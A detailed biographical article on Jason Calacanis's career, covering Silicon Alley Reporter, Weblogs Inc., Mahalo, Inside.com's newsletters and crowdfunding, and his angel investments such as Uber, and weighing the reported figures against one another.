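# Jason Calacanis: a career in technology publishing, angel investing and podcasting

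## Silicon Alley Reporter, 1996 to 2003

Jason Calacanis (born 1970) is an American publisher, investor and podcast host who has worked in the internet business since the mid-1990s. He first became known in New York as the founder of Silicon Alley Reporter, a magazine about the city's internet companies that grew during the dot-com boom and folded after it. He and Brian Alvey, a friend from high school, then started Weblogs Inc., a network of blogs that AOL bought in 2005. Calacanis later ran the search site Mahalo and the news company Inside.com. He became known as an investor through an early stake in the ride-hailing company Uber, and in 2017 he published *Angel*, a book on investing. He has hosted the podcast *This Week in Startups* since 2009 and is one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a show about technology and business.

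### New York's internet business in the 1990s

"Silicon Alley" was the nickname for the internet companies that grew up around the Flatiron Building in Manhattan in the 1990s. Its borders were vague and its companies were small. Intel, 3Com, Cisco, Netscape and Sun alone took in fifteen times as much in a year as all of New York's new media companies did in eighteen months, according to an article that Jaime Levy's studio, Electronic Hollywood, kept among its press cuttings.

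Many of the best-known New York firms made websites, online magazines or advertising, and Calacanis thought this was the right side of the business. "The Connector", Larissa MacFarquhar's 1999 New Yorker profile, which the writer Sheila O'Malley excerpts in *The Books*, sets out his argument. He believed that technology people make the money in the early days of any medium, but that later only creative people in New York and Los Angeles can invent the entertainment and advertising that hold an audience. He told CBS News during the boom that it was "going to be bigger than Wall Street". Henry Blodget, then an internet analyst at Merrill Lynch, told MacFarquhar that New York's companies were small because content isn't big business.

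Young companies like these have little to show a bank, so they raise money by selling shares. An angel investor puts their own money into a company at its earliest stage in return for shares. A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies and keeps a share of the gains. Both depend on deal flow, the supply of investment opportunities that reaches them.

In 1996, before he had a magazine, Calacanis worked for Flatiron Partners, a New York venture capital firm that Fred Wilson and Jerry Colonna had just formed. They wanted a "net native" to help them examine web companies, Wilson recalled in *Jason's Return to VC* on his blog, AVC. In a talk reported in AlleyWatch's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Jason Calacanis*, Calacanis said they paid him $1,000 a month to read business plans and that he had no idea how to read one. One of the companies he looked into was GeoCities,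 a web service that Colonna knew from his previous job at CMGI, an earlier backer. The deal valued GeoCities at $10 million before the new money and $18 million after, so investors paid $8 million for about 44 per cent of it. Yahoo later bought the company for $3.5 billion. Flatiron made 56 times its money, but Calacanis, who had stayed about two months by Wilson's estimate, received none of it.

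### From photocopies to a 300-page magazine

Calacanis grew up in Bay Ridge, Brooklyn, the son of a bar owner and a nurse. According to Fordham News, he studied full time at night at Fordham University while working as a waiter, barback and computer lab technician, and graduated in 1993. He then did computer support at Sony Music, where he connected executives' machines to the internet, and wrote a gossip column for Paper, a New York magazine. He also joined Project Greenhouse, which nurtured new media ventures for AOL, then a dial-up online service. There he built an online community that AOL later acquired, according to *Artful Blogger*, a profile in the Los Angeles Business Journal.

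Silicon Alley Reporter was Calacanis's second magazine. The first, Cyber Surfer, covered online services. He and Alvey started it in 1994, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Business of Blogging* (2005). In *Special Episode* (2020), an interview on Acquired, a podcast about technology companies, Calacanis said that Cyber Surfer ended after he fell out with the publisher five issues in. He said the publisher sued on discovering that Calacanis had trademarked the name for himself.

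The first issue of Silicon Alley Reporter came out in October 1996, though Calacanis told Acquired more than twenty years later that it was 1995. It had sixteen photocopied pages and a masthead that listed him as "Publisher, Editor, and Delivery Boy". Printing it cost about $2,000. By his account, Wilson paid half by buying four advertisements for Flatiron Partners at $250 each, and Jeff Dachis of Razorfish, a web design firm, paid the other half. Calacanis wheeled the copies around Manhattan on a luggage cart, asked internet companies if he could leave twenty in the reception area, and handed out the rest at parties.

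It was a cheap way to distribute a magazine and a good way to meet everyone in the business. The people at Razorfish or iVillage who took a stack from him were readers, possible advertisers and possible subjects. By the fifth issue, he says, he had $20,000 in advertising and a $30,000 bill for printing on proper magazine paper. He says Karol Martesko, an experienced magazine publisher, arranged the printing on his own credit while Calacanis collected money from advertisers. Jann Wenner, the founder of Rolling Stone, then invited Calacanis to run a digital magazine. Calacanis declined because he did not want to be anyone's number two, but he accepted Wenner's help in finding a professional photographer for the covers. O'Malley, who worked at a New York internet company in those years, remembers covers that treated chief executives like film stars.

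The magazine's publisher, Rising Tide Studios, grew quickly. By early 2000 it also published a Los Angeles counterpart, Digital Coast Reporter, and four online titles, including the daily email Silicon Alley Daily. It ran conferences and a radio show as well. Calacanis told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the magazine reached 300 pages that year.

The size of the staff is less certain. Calacanis told Fordham News that he had 75 employees at the age of 27, which would be 1997 or 1998. MacFarquhar, visiting for her 1999 profile, found a staff of eight at the magazine, two of them interns and nobody over thirty. She may have counted only editorial staff, but 75 looks more like the headcount at the company's peak in 2000, which Calacanis seems to have dated a couple of years too early.

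### The list and the conferences

The magazine mattered because of the Silicon Alley 100, a numbered list of the most important people in New York's internet business, first published late in 1997. Calacanis and his staff chose the names informally. AlleyWatch reported that they wrote down about fifty, phoned those people to ask who else belonged, and filled the remaining places from the answers. This gave the staff a reason to call the fifty best-connected people in the industry and ask their opinion of everybody else. Esther Dyson, a technology writer and investor, took first place, followed by the men behind the advertising company DoubleClick. Each new edition moved people up or down, so they had a reason to check the list again.

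MacFarquhar attributes the list's pull to its ranking of importance, which nobody can measure. People could argue about it more than they could about a table of company revenues, and the arguments advertised the magazine. People on the list advertised it too. In January 1999 Edge, the literary agent John Brockman's website, republished his entry, at number 32, as *Silicon Alley Reporter 100* (1999). One person who had made the list twice told MacFarquhar that it created "tremendous resentment", and that people who said nasty things about Calacanis in private were as nice as could be to his face.

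Calacanis told MacFarquhar that people he left off his list were wrong to think his love would have made them successful. He was franker later, telling Acquired that people begged him to move them up ten places and telling the AlleyWatch audience that the makers of such lists are "just making it up".

The conferences appealed to the same desire for rank. MacFarquhar describes dinners within parties and interviews within panels. Anyone could pay to enter some events, others admitted only important people, and at others important people got in free while the other guests paid to meet them. Few chief executives could resist appearing before their colleagues as thinkers, so the conferences did not even cover most speakers' expenses. In a game called Ready, Set, Pitch!, would-be founders asked a panel of investors for money in front of an audience. Calacanis later ran startup events with a similar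 format.

A Salon reporter at Calacanis's Silicon Alley 2000 conference that March found the room nearly empty for a panel with etoy, a Swiss group of art pranksters then famous for a legal fight with the toy retailer eToys. After the panel on venture capital, the queue to shake hands with the speakers ran almost out of the door. Founders wanted to meet investors, who were looking for companies to fund.

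He had little money to invest then, so the contacts were mostly useful later. He met Travis Kalanick, who was running a file-sharing company called Scour, by interviewing him for Digital Coast Reporter. About a decade later, Kalanick was raising money for Uber. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that a series of networking events in Los Angeles made Calacanis well known among venture investors, and David Cremin, a California venture capitalist, told the paper that Calacanis had sought them out.

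### The dispute over favourable coverage

The people the magazine covered were also its advertisers, conference speakers and candidates for its list. An editor in that position has reason to go easy on nearly everyone he covers, since he could lose an advertisement or a speaker over a hostile article.

The overlap went back to the first issue, when one of the two founding advertisers was a venture capital firm that had paid Calacanis to read business plans. The list had a milder version of the same problem. Salon noticed that the 2000 edition included several of his friends and colleagues, among them the editor of the film site indieWIRE, which shared a publisher with the magazine.

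Silicon Alley Reporter did run at least one hostile article, though its subject was a Texas company rather than one from Silicon Alley. Calacanis told Acquired that he once described Broadcast.com, Mark Cuban's internet broadcasting company, as a billion dollars' worth of hot air. Cuban challenged him, the company's revenue jumped, and Calacanis took the remark back. The two became friends, and Cuban later invested in Weblogs Inc.

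When Silicon Alley Reporter closed, Anna Wheatley, editor-in-chief of AlleyCat News, which competed for the same readers, called Calacanis "the cheerleader of Silicon Alley". She said that Silicon Alley Reporter's ties to parties and celebrity chief executives had never been appropriate for a business title. Ryan Naraine quoted her in *Silicon Alley Reporter Goes Under*, a report of October 2001. A few months earlier, an outside observer had described AlleyCat News as the "more cheerleader-ish" of the two in *Why New York could rule new media* (2001), an article on NewsWatch.

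Fred Wilson's judgement carries more weight because he and his wife were friends of the magazine, with no rival title to protect. Wilson had hired Calacanis and bought one of his first advertisements, and Wilson's wife had run sales at the Reporter. Some years later, Calacanis boasted on his blog of beating @NY, an email newsletter that the journalists Tom Watson and Jason Chervokas had founded to cover the same companies. Wilson answered in *Revisionist History* on AVC that Silicon Alley Reporter was the style section of the New York boom and @NY was its Wall Street Journal, because the Reporter covered the parties while @NY told readers which strategies were working. His wife made the same point, writing that the magazine was a great shot that never went into the basket.

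Wilson also thought @NY had come out ahead in the end. Its founders had sold it to Alan Meckler's internet.com in April 1999 (Writers Write, *Internet.com acquires @NY and SiliconAlleyJobs.com Websites*, 1999), well before the market fell.

### Collapse and sale

Silicon Alley Reporter relied on advertising from internet companies, so its revenue fell when those companies ran out of money. Rising Tide's revenue peaked at about $12 million in 2000, Calacanis told Thuresson in the Los Angeles Business Journal article *Digital Newsletter Seeks Buyer Amid Online Ad Slump*. The newspaper's later profile, *Artful Blogger*, gave the figure as $11.6 million, with a fall to $3 million the following year. Calacanis cut the staff from 55 to 25 and closed the seven-person office in Santa Monica. Wheatley's magazine was also struggling and had gone from twelve issues a year to four, but its main advertisers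 were lawyers and accountants, and she told Naraine that it depended less on dot-com advertising than Silicon Alley Reporter did.

On 8 October 2001 Calacanis confirmed that the magazine was finished. He told the New York Times that a magazine about the internet was now like one about refrigerators: "What can you say about them? They work." *Silicon Alley Reporter Is Gone* (2001), on the technology site Techdirt, quoted the line and called it a great soundbite and a silly comment. Calacanis told Naraine that 90 per cent of innovation on the internet would now come from three or four large companies such as AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft, but two years later he was starting an internet company himself.

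The magazine became Venture Reporter, which was to appear six times a year and cover investment in fields such as wireless, security and life sciences. The business changed along with the name, from selling advertisers access to readers to selling information to investors. The main product was a database of more than 9,000 companies and 27,000 contacts. It had about 200 subscribers at $1,000 a year, or about $200,000 in annual revenue. Research reports at $600 each brought in more, with about 2,000 customers in their first five months, or $1.2 million if each bought one. These estimates roughly fit the current revenue of a "couple million" a year that Calacanis reported to Thuresson.

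The company still could not carry the debt left over from its advertising years. Calacanis hired a restructuring firm and looked for a buyer, but ruled out Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep trading while a court supervises its debts. MIT Technology Review later credited the makeover with narrowly saving the company, which is fair, although the remaining business was small enough to need a new owner.

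Accounts disagree about who bought the business. MIT Technology Review, the Los Angeles Business Journal and Wilson all name Wicks, a business publisher, and the dates support this. Rafat Ali, who had worked for Calacanis, reported the buyout on his site, paidContent.org, in April 2003. Calacanis used money from the sale to start Weblogs Inc. that September, months before Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, was involved. However, the biography on Edge's *Jason Calacanis* page says that Dow Jones acquired the business in the first quarter of 2004, and Calacanis usually says that he sold to Dow Jones. Writers Write's *Dow Jones to Acquire Alternative Investor Group* (2004) reports that Dow Jones agreed in March 2004 to buy Wicks's Alternative Investor Group, a collection of databases and newsletters for investors. Venture Reporter was almost certainly sold for the second time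 in that deal.

Dow Jones paid $85 million for the Alternative Investor Group, which had revenue of $23.1 million in 2003, according to the company's announcement, published by Finextra as *Dow Jones to buy Alternative Investor Group for $85 million*. The group's revenue was about ten times what Rising Tide had been making, so the price doesn't indicate the value of Venture Reporter. Wicks never disclosed what it paid for it. Calacanis told Acquired that he got two years' salary, and he also got $100,000, according to AlleyWatch's report of his talk. He stayed with the business until 2004.

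Before the crash, Calacanis had refused a much better offer of $20 million for the company from Meckler, who had bought @NY. Only Calacanis gives the $20 million figure, though Naraine's 2001 report also mentions offers he had turned down over the previous two years. Calacanis says he owned 85 to 90 per cent of the company, so by his numbers the refusal cost him $17 million or more. He told Acquired that he had been angry about the crash and the attacks of 11 September, and angry at himself for not taking the money.

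## Weblogs Inc., Mahalo and Inside.com

### Why a network

Two of Calacanis's former employees gave him the idea for his next company. Xeni Jardin was contributing to the group blog Boing Boing, and Rafat Ali had started paidContent. Calacanis saw that readers liked their unedited posts at least as much as magazine articles. He also learned that two of his former writers were earning more from blogs than he had paid them, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

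But he and Brian Alvey could not see how a single blog would grow. A blog usually had one author, a narrow subject and a small audience, and Alvey told MIT Technology Review that they couldn't work out when one would hire a second employee. Google's AdSense, which places advertisements on other people's websites and shares the revenue, paid little until a site had hundreds of thousands of page views a month, and companies that bought space directly wanted at least a million. Many small blogs under one owner could pool their traffic and send readers to one another, and a quiet day on one blog mattered less if a related one had something new. The business plan called for more than 300 blogs.

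Weblogs Inc. launched on 1 January 2004. Alvey, who had built TV Guide's website in the 1990s, wrote the publishing software from scratch because he thought that commercial programs such as Movable Type could not handle hundreds of blogs or produce the reports he wanted. Recruiting writers was harder. The founders tried to buy established blogs or partner with them, but most owners refused. Calacanis said that nineteen out of twenty also turned down shares in Weblogs Inc. Many had lost out in the dot-com crash and wanted a paycheck.

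The company hired freelancers on monthly contracts worth between $100 and $3,000, depending partly on how often they posted. It kept the copyright in everything they wrote, so a buyer could later take over the blogs without negotiating with each writer.

Peter Rojas wrote Gizmodo, a blog about gadgets, for Nick Denton's rival network, Gawker Media. Rojas wanted equity, but Denton wouldn't give him any. Calacanis did, though he never disclosed how much, and in March 2004 Rojas launched Engadget, another gadget blog, for Weblogs Inc. It became the network's most popular blog and, by the end of 2005, was reportedly the third most popular blog on the web by the number of sites linking to it.

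### What the blogs cost and earned

In 2005, Calacanis told MIT Technology Review that the network paid about 80 bloggers an average of $500 to $600 a month and earned $1,000 a day from AdSense. By those figures, the bloggers cost roughly $40,000 to $48,000 a month, while AdSense brought in only about $30,000. The company also had ten full-time staff.

Directly sold advertisements had to make up the difference, and Calacanis said they supplied most of the revenue. Advertisers such as Volvo and Palm paid $4 to $12 for every thousand times an advertisement appeared, compared with $1 to $4 for those placed automatically by Google and similar services. But the network's 60 million monthly page views averaged 750,000 per blog, below the million that a direct advertiser expected. The typical blog was too small to attract these advertisers by itself, so the network relied on its few large blogs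 to attract them. It helped that more than half of the advertisers bought space on several blogs.

AdSense revenue grew that year from an average of $580 a day in January to $2,335 on one day in July, according to MediaPost's *AOL To Buy Weblogs*. At that rate, AdSense would have brought in $70,000 a month, enough to pay the freelancers and cover part of the staff costs. Calacanis wrote on his blog that even $2,000 a day fell far short of what he paid his team.

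Weblogs Inc. did not tie a blogger's pay to the advertising on their blog. Calacanis argued that readers would not put up with writers who chased traffic by posting about celebrities. He was less strict about the advertisements, and sold "adverposts", which looked like blog posts but were labelled. He dropped the rule about pay at Mahalo, his next company.

### The sale to AOL

AOL agreed to buy Weblogs Inc., which had 85 blogs, in October 2005. MediaPost and Reuters gave the price as $25 million, which neither side would confirm. Ali's paidContent, which broke the story, had heard two other figures, quoted in Writers Write's *AOL to Acquire Weblogs, Inc* (2005). One was about $20 million as an earn-out, in which the sellers get the full price only if the business meets certain targets. The other was $30 million to $35 million, though paidContent pointed out that the sellers stood to benefit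 if people believed the higher number. Calacanis's later companies have given the price as $30 million. An earn-out could explain why the figures differ, but the terms are still private, and $25 million is the figure best supported by reports from the time.

The founders got a good price. Calacanis had recently told a conference panel that Weblogs Inc. was bringing in $2 million a year, so AOL paid about twelve times its revenue. Earlier that year, the New York Times Company had paid about ten times revenue for About.com, a much larger business. AOL was losing dial-up subscribers and wanted more pages on which to sell advertising. The founders kept one blog, HackADay, out of the deal. Its readers swapped instructions for modifying electronics, and Calacanis expected somebody to post a guide to hacking an AOL product soon.

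AOL made Calacanis a senior vice president and general manager of Netscape, once the leading web browser. In July 2006 he relaunched Netscape's website as a social bookmarking service, where readers shared links to news stories, according to his biography on TWiT, a podcast network. He resigned that November and joined the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in December.

When the sale was announced, the media critic Jeff Jarvis warned that "AOL has a history of buying things and killing them". He was mostly right, though it took several years. AOL dropped the Weblogs name in 2010 and closed Download Squad, a software blog, in 2011. In February 2015 it shut Joystiq, which covered video games, and TUAW, which covered Apple, and folded both into Engadget, which has outlasted most of the network. Autoblog lost its staff in 2024, when the Arena Group, a publisher, bought the site and hired new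 writers. Another company bought the TUAW name that year and used it to publish AI-generated articles, some under the names of people who had worked there.

### Mahalo's search pages

Mahalo.com Inc. dates from 25 October 2006, a few weeks before Calacanis left AOL, according to Inside.com's *Form C* (2018). American companies file a Form C with the Securities and Exchange Commission before raising money from the public through crowdfunding. Mahalo later became Inside.com, so the filing covers both. Sequoia was the leading investor, and News Corporation, CBS, Elon Musk and Mark Cuban also invested. Together they put in about $20 million, most of it in May 2007, when the company issued 4.4 million shares at $4.16 each.

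The site opened that month as a "human-powered search engine". Staff in Santa Monica and freelancers elsewhere took a popular search term, looked through the websites about it and threw out the spam. They then made a results page with links to the seven best sites, followed by other links sorted by type and some results from Google.

People could do this for only a small share of possible searches. Mahalo had 4,000 pages at launch and reached 100,000 in late 2008. Calacanis said in TechRadar's *I want to build the next Yahoo or Wikipedia* that its search results were better than Google's because people had checked them, and that its articles were better than Wikipedia's because he paid the writers. The site had 4.6 million visitors that August. He hoped for 5 or 10 per cent of the search market.

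Mahalo was trying to replace Google but depended on it for much of its traffic and for its income. People who searched Google for a popular subject might click on a Mahalo page and see advertisements that Google supplied through AdSense. Calacanis had also made enemies by saying at conferences that search engine optimisation, the work of getting pages to rank higher in search results, was "bullshit", even though Mahalo needed its own pages to rank well.

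Most of the pages did not earn much, either. In June 2009, the Los Angeles Times' *Mahalo 2.0* reported that the company had been paying contractors $10 an hour to build and update them. Only about a third of the pages brought in more than $10 a year, the cost of one hour of a contractor's time. A few did far better, including a page on that year's American stimulus package that earned about $3,000 a month.

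Mahalo responded by opening the site to anyone and sharing each page's advertising revenue with the person who built it. If a page earned nothing, the writer now bore the loss. Writers also had an incentive to choose subjects by search volume, which Calacanis had wanted to prevent at Weblogs Inc. The new page editor fetched links, videos and news stories from other search engines, and the writer chose among them and added a little text.

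Critics thought many of these pages were too thin to be useful. Matt Cutts, the engineer who led Google's work against spam, called them "cookie cutter" and said they had no original content. In his defence, Calacanis had told TechRadar that he paid real people to write and check good pages. That was more convincing in 2008, when Mahalo still paid by the hour, than after it began relying on strangers working for a share of a few dollars.

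### The Panda update

In late February 2011 Google changed its search ranking to demote pages it judged to be low quality. The change, known as the Panda update, was widely seen as an attack on "content farms", sites that published large numbers of cheap articles on popular search terms. Sistrix, a company that tracks search rankings, estimated that Mahalo's traffic from Google fell by more than 75 per cent.

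Within days Mahalo cut its staff by 10 per cent and suspended the programme that paid freelancers for pages. socalTECH's *Mahalo Chops Headcount, Says Report* (2011) cited a company email about a "significant dip" in traffic and revenue. Demand Media, a larger publisher of how-to articles in the same city, said the update had no material effect on its business.

Calacanis has since given larger figures for Mahalo's size and decline. He has said that the site had 50 to 60 million visitors a month and that he had to lay off 75 writers. In 2014 he put the layoffs at 80 full-time remote workers and said that the site had once made $10 million a year from advertising. Another figure for its audience, 15 million a month, fits better with what he told the Los Angeles Times in 2009, when he hoped to reach somewhere between the teens and 25 million.

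The layoff figures are easier to reconcile. If 75 people had been 10 per cent of the staff, Mahalo would have employed 750, but it had only 35 employees two years later. He was probably counting freelancers, who lost their work when the programme stopped but would not have been counted as staff.

He blamed Google and Cutts for killing the company. The update did great damage, but Mahalo had already failed to become a search engine. Calacanis told the Los Angeles Business Journal in 2011 that Google's hold on search was too strong for anyone to break. By early 2013 he was calling the how-to business, with its cheap freelance articles, a "race to the bottom", though the newspaper observed that Mahalo had been as complicit as anyone.

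### Video and a news app

Mahalo turned to instructional videos and apps, and then to making shows for YouTube. By early 2013 it had nine channels that YouTube fully or partly funded, under a $100 million scheme to attract original programmes. They included a cooking show, a weight-loss show and one about mixed martial arts. Calacanis planned to add 15 channels a year for five years, keep the most popular and let them support the business, as Engadget and Autoblog had done at Weblogs Inc.

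He had also bought the web address Inside.com, which was to be the company's new name. Around the same time he was winding down most of his podcast network, ThisWeekIn, because he did not think podcasting could produce the $30 million or $40 million in revenue he wanted. He said Mahalo was breaking even on its operations and still had millions in the bank, and he called it "a double but not a home run". Shawn Colo, a co-founder of Demand Media, thought video suited the company better than search had, but doubted that the profits would cover such polished production.

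Inside.com opened in January 2014 as a news app for phones. Its staff chose and summarised more than a thousand stories a day. Calacanis said that Mahalo still made seven figures a year but that he would not invest in it further.

The app lasted two years. "I've failed", he wrote in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Jason Calacanis admits Inside.com news app failed, pivots to an email service*. He said people preferred to follow links their friends shared on social networks, and few wanted an app just for news. But people were opening the company's email alerts, so he decided to put the summaries in an email.

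Calacanis gave the numbers in Business Insider's *This startup veteran wants to use email to build the next media* (2016). Half a million people had downloaded the app, but only 1 per cent of them used it every day, while about 40 per cent of the people on the mailing list used the email. He called this forty times the return, but the mailing list was smaller than the number of downloads. He reported 180,000 addresses when he closed the app, and 40 per cent of those is 72,000 readers, about fourteen times the app's 5,000 daily users. Email also cost 90 per cent less because it needed no developers.

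### Newsletters and their forecasts

In September 2016 Calacanis announced that Inside.com would launch 250 newsletters. The company proposed subjects on its website and started a newsletter once enough people had signed up for it, at first 1,000 and later 2,000, so each new title had readers from its first day. Writers summarised and linked to stories from other publications and did some original reporting. By August 2017, Nieman Lab reported, five full-time staff and about ten freelancers were producing 30 newsletters, on subjects from bitcoin to beer, for about 300,000 subscribers. Readers could pay $10 a month to remove the advertisements from one newsletter, or $25 for all of them, but few did. The more popular titles had a couple of hundred paying readers each.

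The company turned to crowdfunding in June 2018, letting anyone invest $1,000 or more through SeedInvest, a website for buying stakes in startups. In its Form C filing, the company described Mahalo much more harshly than Calacanis had. It disclosed losses of $23.6 million since 2006 and a "previously failed business model". It had about $165,000 in cash at the end of May, and its accountants doubted that it could continue for another year without new money. More than a quarter of its revenue early that year still came from its old business. The filing also disclosed that SeedInvest had paid $50,000 to sponsor one of Calacanis's startup events the year before.

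The presentation for investors, attached to the same filing, was far more hopeful. It forecast annual revenue of $3 million by the end of 2018 and $12 million by the end of 2019. In the longer run, 250 newsletters making $500,000 each would take the company to $100 million a year. (They would in fact make $125 million.)

The results appear in that filing, in Nieman Lab's *Inside Inside's new local newsletters and its plans to keep scaling* (2019) and in Inside.com's second *Form C* (2021):

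| Year | Forecast revenue | Reported revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | $489,887 | $147,055 |
| 2017 | – | $465,172 | $364,035 |
| 2018 | $3 million | $1.1 million | – |
| 2019 | $12 million | $1,832,264 | $564,715 |
| 2020 | – | $1,896,741 | $23,708 |

The forecasts may have meant the yearly rate that sales would reach by December, rather than the total for the calendar year. The second would still be wrong, because a company selling at a rate of $12 million a year at the end of 2019 would not have made less than $2 million in 2020.

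The presentation had also forecast 50 newsletters and 600,000 active subscribers by the end of 2018. By February 2019 Inside.com had 50 newsletters and 750,000 active subscriptions, although one person could hold several. Its revenue, however, was only about a third of the forecast. Only about a thousand people paid for subscriptions, which brought in 10 to 15 per cent of revenue, so the business depended almost entirely on advertising.

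The company then cut back to 14 newsletters and did better. It had revenue of more than $2.8 million in the first nine months of 2021 and had been profitable for six months, according to *Inside.com*, Republic's page for the company's next crowdfunding campaign. That pace works out to about $267,000 a year per newsletter on average, including revenue from online events. The 2018 presentation had assumed $250,000 to $1 million for each, so the company had reached the bottom of that range, but with 14 newsletters instead of 250.

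### The last crowdfunding campaign

Inside.com had raised about $2.7 million in the SeedInvest round, $250,000 of it from Calacanis. In November 2021 it asked for up to $5 million more on Republic, another crowdfunding site, with a minimum investment of $100. The company wanted to hold weekly events and build a social network for professionals.

The campaign started slowly. Adam Ryan, who covered the media business for Workweek, noted in *Week of 11/30/2021* (2021) that it had raised $14,050 from 46 people in about a day. The Hustle, another newsletter company, had raised more than $300,000 from its readers in two days in 2017. Ryan pointed to the missing newsletters, called the campaign a last attempt to save the business and saw no promising future for it. He was right about the slow growth up to 2020 but gave little weight to the improvement in 2021.

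The company moved the deadline from February to 27 April 2022 in an amended filing, *Form C/A* (2022). Alex Medick, its chief marketing officer, told investors in *A 2022 Update and Why We're Extending Our Campaign* (2022) that the extension would give the company time to share good news about its growth, and promised them invitations to test the social network at the end of February. The campaign closed on 28 April after raising $783,302, less than a sixth of the maximum, from 1,497 people, who invested about $520 each on average.

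The social network launched, and Medick answered questions about it on Product Hunt's *Inside.com*, a page on a website where companies present new products. Medick said that Inside.com had built the software itself so that it would work with its newsletters, events and advertising. Cryptocurrency News Now's *Semafor to buy out Bankman-Fried's stake* (2023), a newsletter copied onto a blog in January 2023, lists "Inside Coffee Break" events for that month, which suggests that the company was still running them. There is no known published account of what happened to Inside.com after that, or of whether the people who invested through Republic got anything back.

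## Angel investing, LAUNCH and the book Angel

### Sequoia's scout programme

Mahalo failed as a search engine, but Sequoia, its main investor, soon gave Calacanis money to put into other people's startups. He explained how this happened in a talk to fund managers in New York, posted as *How to Invest in the Next Uber with Jason Calacanis* (2023). He had introduced the firm to Tesla, Twitter and the online games company Zynga, all run by friends of his. Sequoia turned down all three. Roelof Botha, one of its partners, then suggested that Calacanis invest some of the firm's money himself.

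In a scout programme, a venture capital firm gives outsiders money to invest and shares the gains with them. Calacanis calls himself Sequoia's first scout, and in Vincent's *Smart Humans Jason Calacanis Transcript* he guessed that he started in 2009. Most of the scouts were founders of companies Sequoia had already backed. They usually invested about $30,000 at a time and could initially draw on about $100,000 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in *25K Becomes $110 Million In 5 Years* (2015). Sifted names Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Sam Altman among the other scouts.

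These were tiny sums for Sequoia, which wanted an early look at companies that might need millions later. Startups had become so cheap to create that its partners could not keep track of them all. The firm told scouts to let founders know where the money came from, but it invested through companies with names like Dragonsteed LLC to hide the deals from rivals.

Calacanis says that he and Sequoia split the gains evenly, but Botha told the Journal that most of the gains went to the scout and to Sequoia's limited partners, the people and institutions whose money the firm invests. Other scouts and Sequoia's own partners got a small piece, so Calacanis's share was probably a little under half. It was still a very good deal, since by his account venture firms usually keep 20 per cent of the gains and Sequoia kept 30. He also risked none of his own money.

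### The Uber investment

Calacanis appears to have invested in Uber in 2010. The Journal's article of November 2015 put the investment five years earlier, and Fortune (2016) gives 2010 as the year that Cyan Banister, another angel in the round, invested. Calacanis was a scout by then, and Matthews (2015) reported in *How Silcon Valley Keeps Its ‘Secretive Ecosystem Of Cash’ On The Down-Low* that the $25,000 came from Sequoia. Some biographies place the investment during his job at Sequoia, from December 2006 to May 2007, but Uber did not exist then. Calacanis has said that he bought the shares in 2008 or 2009, which is also too early.

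Fortune (2014) lists Calacanis among the angels in the Uber funding round led by First Round Capital, a venture capital firm. The round valued Uber at about $4 million before the new money, and the investors put in $1.5 million altogether. Uber was then worth about $5.5 million, so $25,000 bought about 0.45 per cent of it.

Calacanis has called himself the third investor in Uber, and his investment company, LAUNCH, told prospective investors that he "led" the investment. He may have committed early, but he supplied less than 2 per cent of the round.

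Another article in Fortune (June 2014) estimated that Uber's first angels had made about 2,000 times their money, which would put Calacanis's stake at $50 million. The Journal's figure the next year was $110 million. By 2017 the usual figure was about $100 million, or 4,000 times the original investment.

Uber's value had risen much more. 4books, which publishes summaries of business books, puts it at $70 billion, and 0.45 per cent of that would be about $318 million. But Uber had issued new shares whenever it raised money, so each old share represented a smaller part of the company. A stake of $100 million implies that Calacanis's holding had shrunk to about 0.14 per cent. This dilution makes the growth in a startup's valuation a poor guide to what its first backers made.

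The subtitle of *Angel* describes an investor who "turned $100,000 into $100,000,000", a gain of 1,000 times rather than 4,000. The $100,000 is probably his allowance as a scout, a quarter of which went into Uber, but he told the New York audience that Uber was among his first seven investments, and seven at $25,000 each would have cost $175,000. The money for Uber was Sequoia's, and so was about half of the gain, so a $100 million stake would have been worth at most about $50 million to Calacanis before tax.

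The amount he has actually received is not public. Uber's shares began trading publicly in 2019, so he could have sold his. But in an interview in 2021 or later, he said he still owned his original shares and would hold them for another decade. If so, he had not turned that $100 million into cash, and its value depended on Uber's share price.

### Thumbtack, Robinhood and Calm

Calacanis's first seven scout investments also included DataStax, a database company, and Thumbtack, a website for hiring local tradespeople and tutors. The scout programme helped connect Sequoia with Thumbtack. Its co-founder Marco Zappacosta told StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, that Calacanis introduced him to Botha in autumn 2010. Sequoia later invested, and Thumbtack went on to raise $148 million in three rounds within 14 months. Calacanis shares the credit with another angel investor, who had introduced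 Zappacosta to Bryan Schreier, the Sequoia partner who joined Thumbtack's board.

LAUNCH also lists Robinhood, the share-trading app, as one of his scout investments. Robinhood went public in 2021, but the size of his stake and the amount he made from it are not public.

He invested in Calm, a meditation app, through a syndicate he ran on AngelList, a website for startup investing. In a syndicate, a group of investors put money into a startup together behind one lead investor. He must have invested well before March 2018, although some accounts date the deal to that year, because LAUNCH says Calm was valued at $5 million when he invested, and by that March it was worth $250 million. Calm reached $1 billion in February 2019, 200 times the valuation at which he bought in. According to notes on Podfriend, a podcast directory, he discussed a 200-fold return on an AngelList syndicate deal in an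 interview. That deal may well be Calm, though dilution would have made his return at the 2019 valuation smaller than 200-fold.

### The advice in *Angel*

HarperCollins published *Angel* in July 2017. In the book, Calacanis advises beginners to start with syndicates, where they can invest small amounts and watch how a more experienced investor chooses companies. He then advises them to make many small investments directly and put more money into the companies that do well. According to 4books, he recommends spending a couple of years in Silicon Valley and learning on the job.

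In his New York talk, he updated the book's advice on judging founders. He prefers teams of two or three so that the others can carry on if one founder quits, which often happens. He wants at least one founder to be able to build the product, because a team without a developer or designer will spend its money on outside contractors and learn little from the work. He also looks at how quickly the team improves the product and whether customers like it. He pays less attention to forecasts of market size, which he considers more useful for comparing established companies such as Netflix and Disney.

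This is sensible advice, but thousands of startups would pass those tests. Calacanis has said that nobody investing this early can tell the top 2 per cent of applicants from the top 8 or 16 per cent. If he is right, a careful investor can rule out weak companies but can't identify the next Uber among the good ones, and so needs to own shares in many of them.

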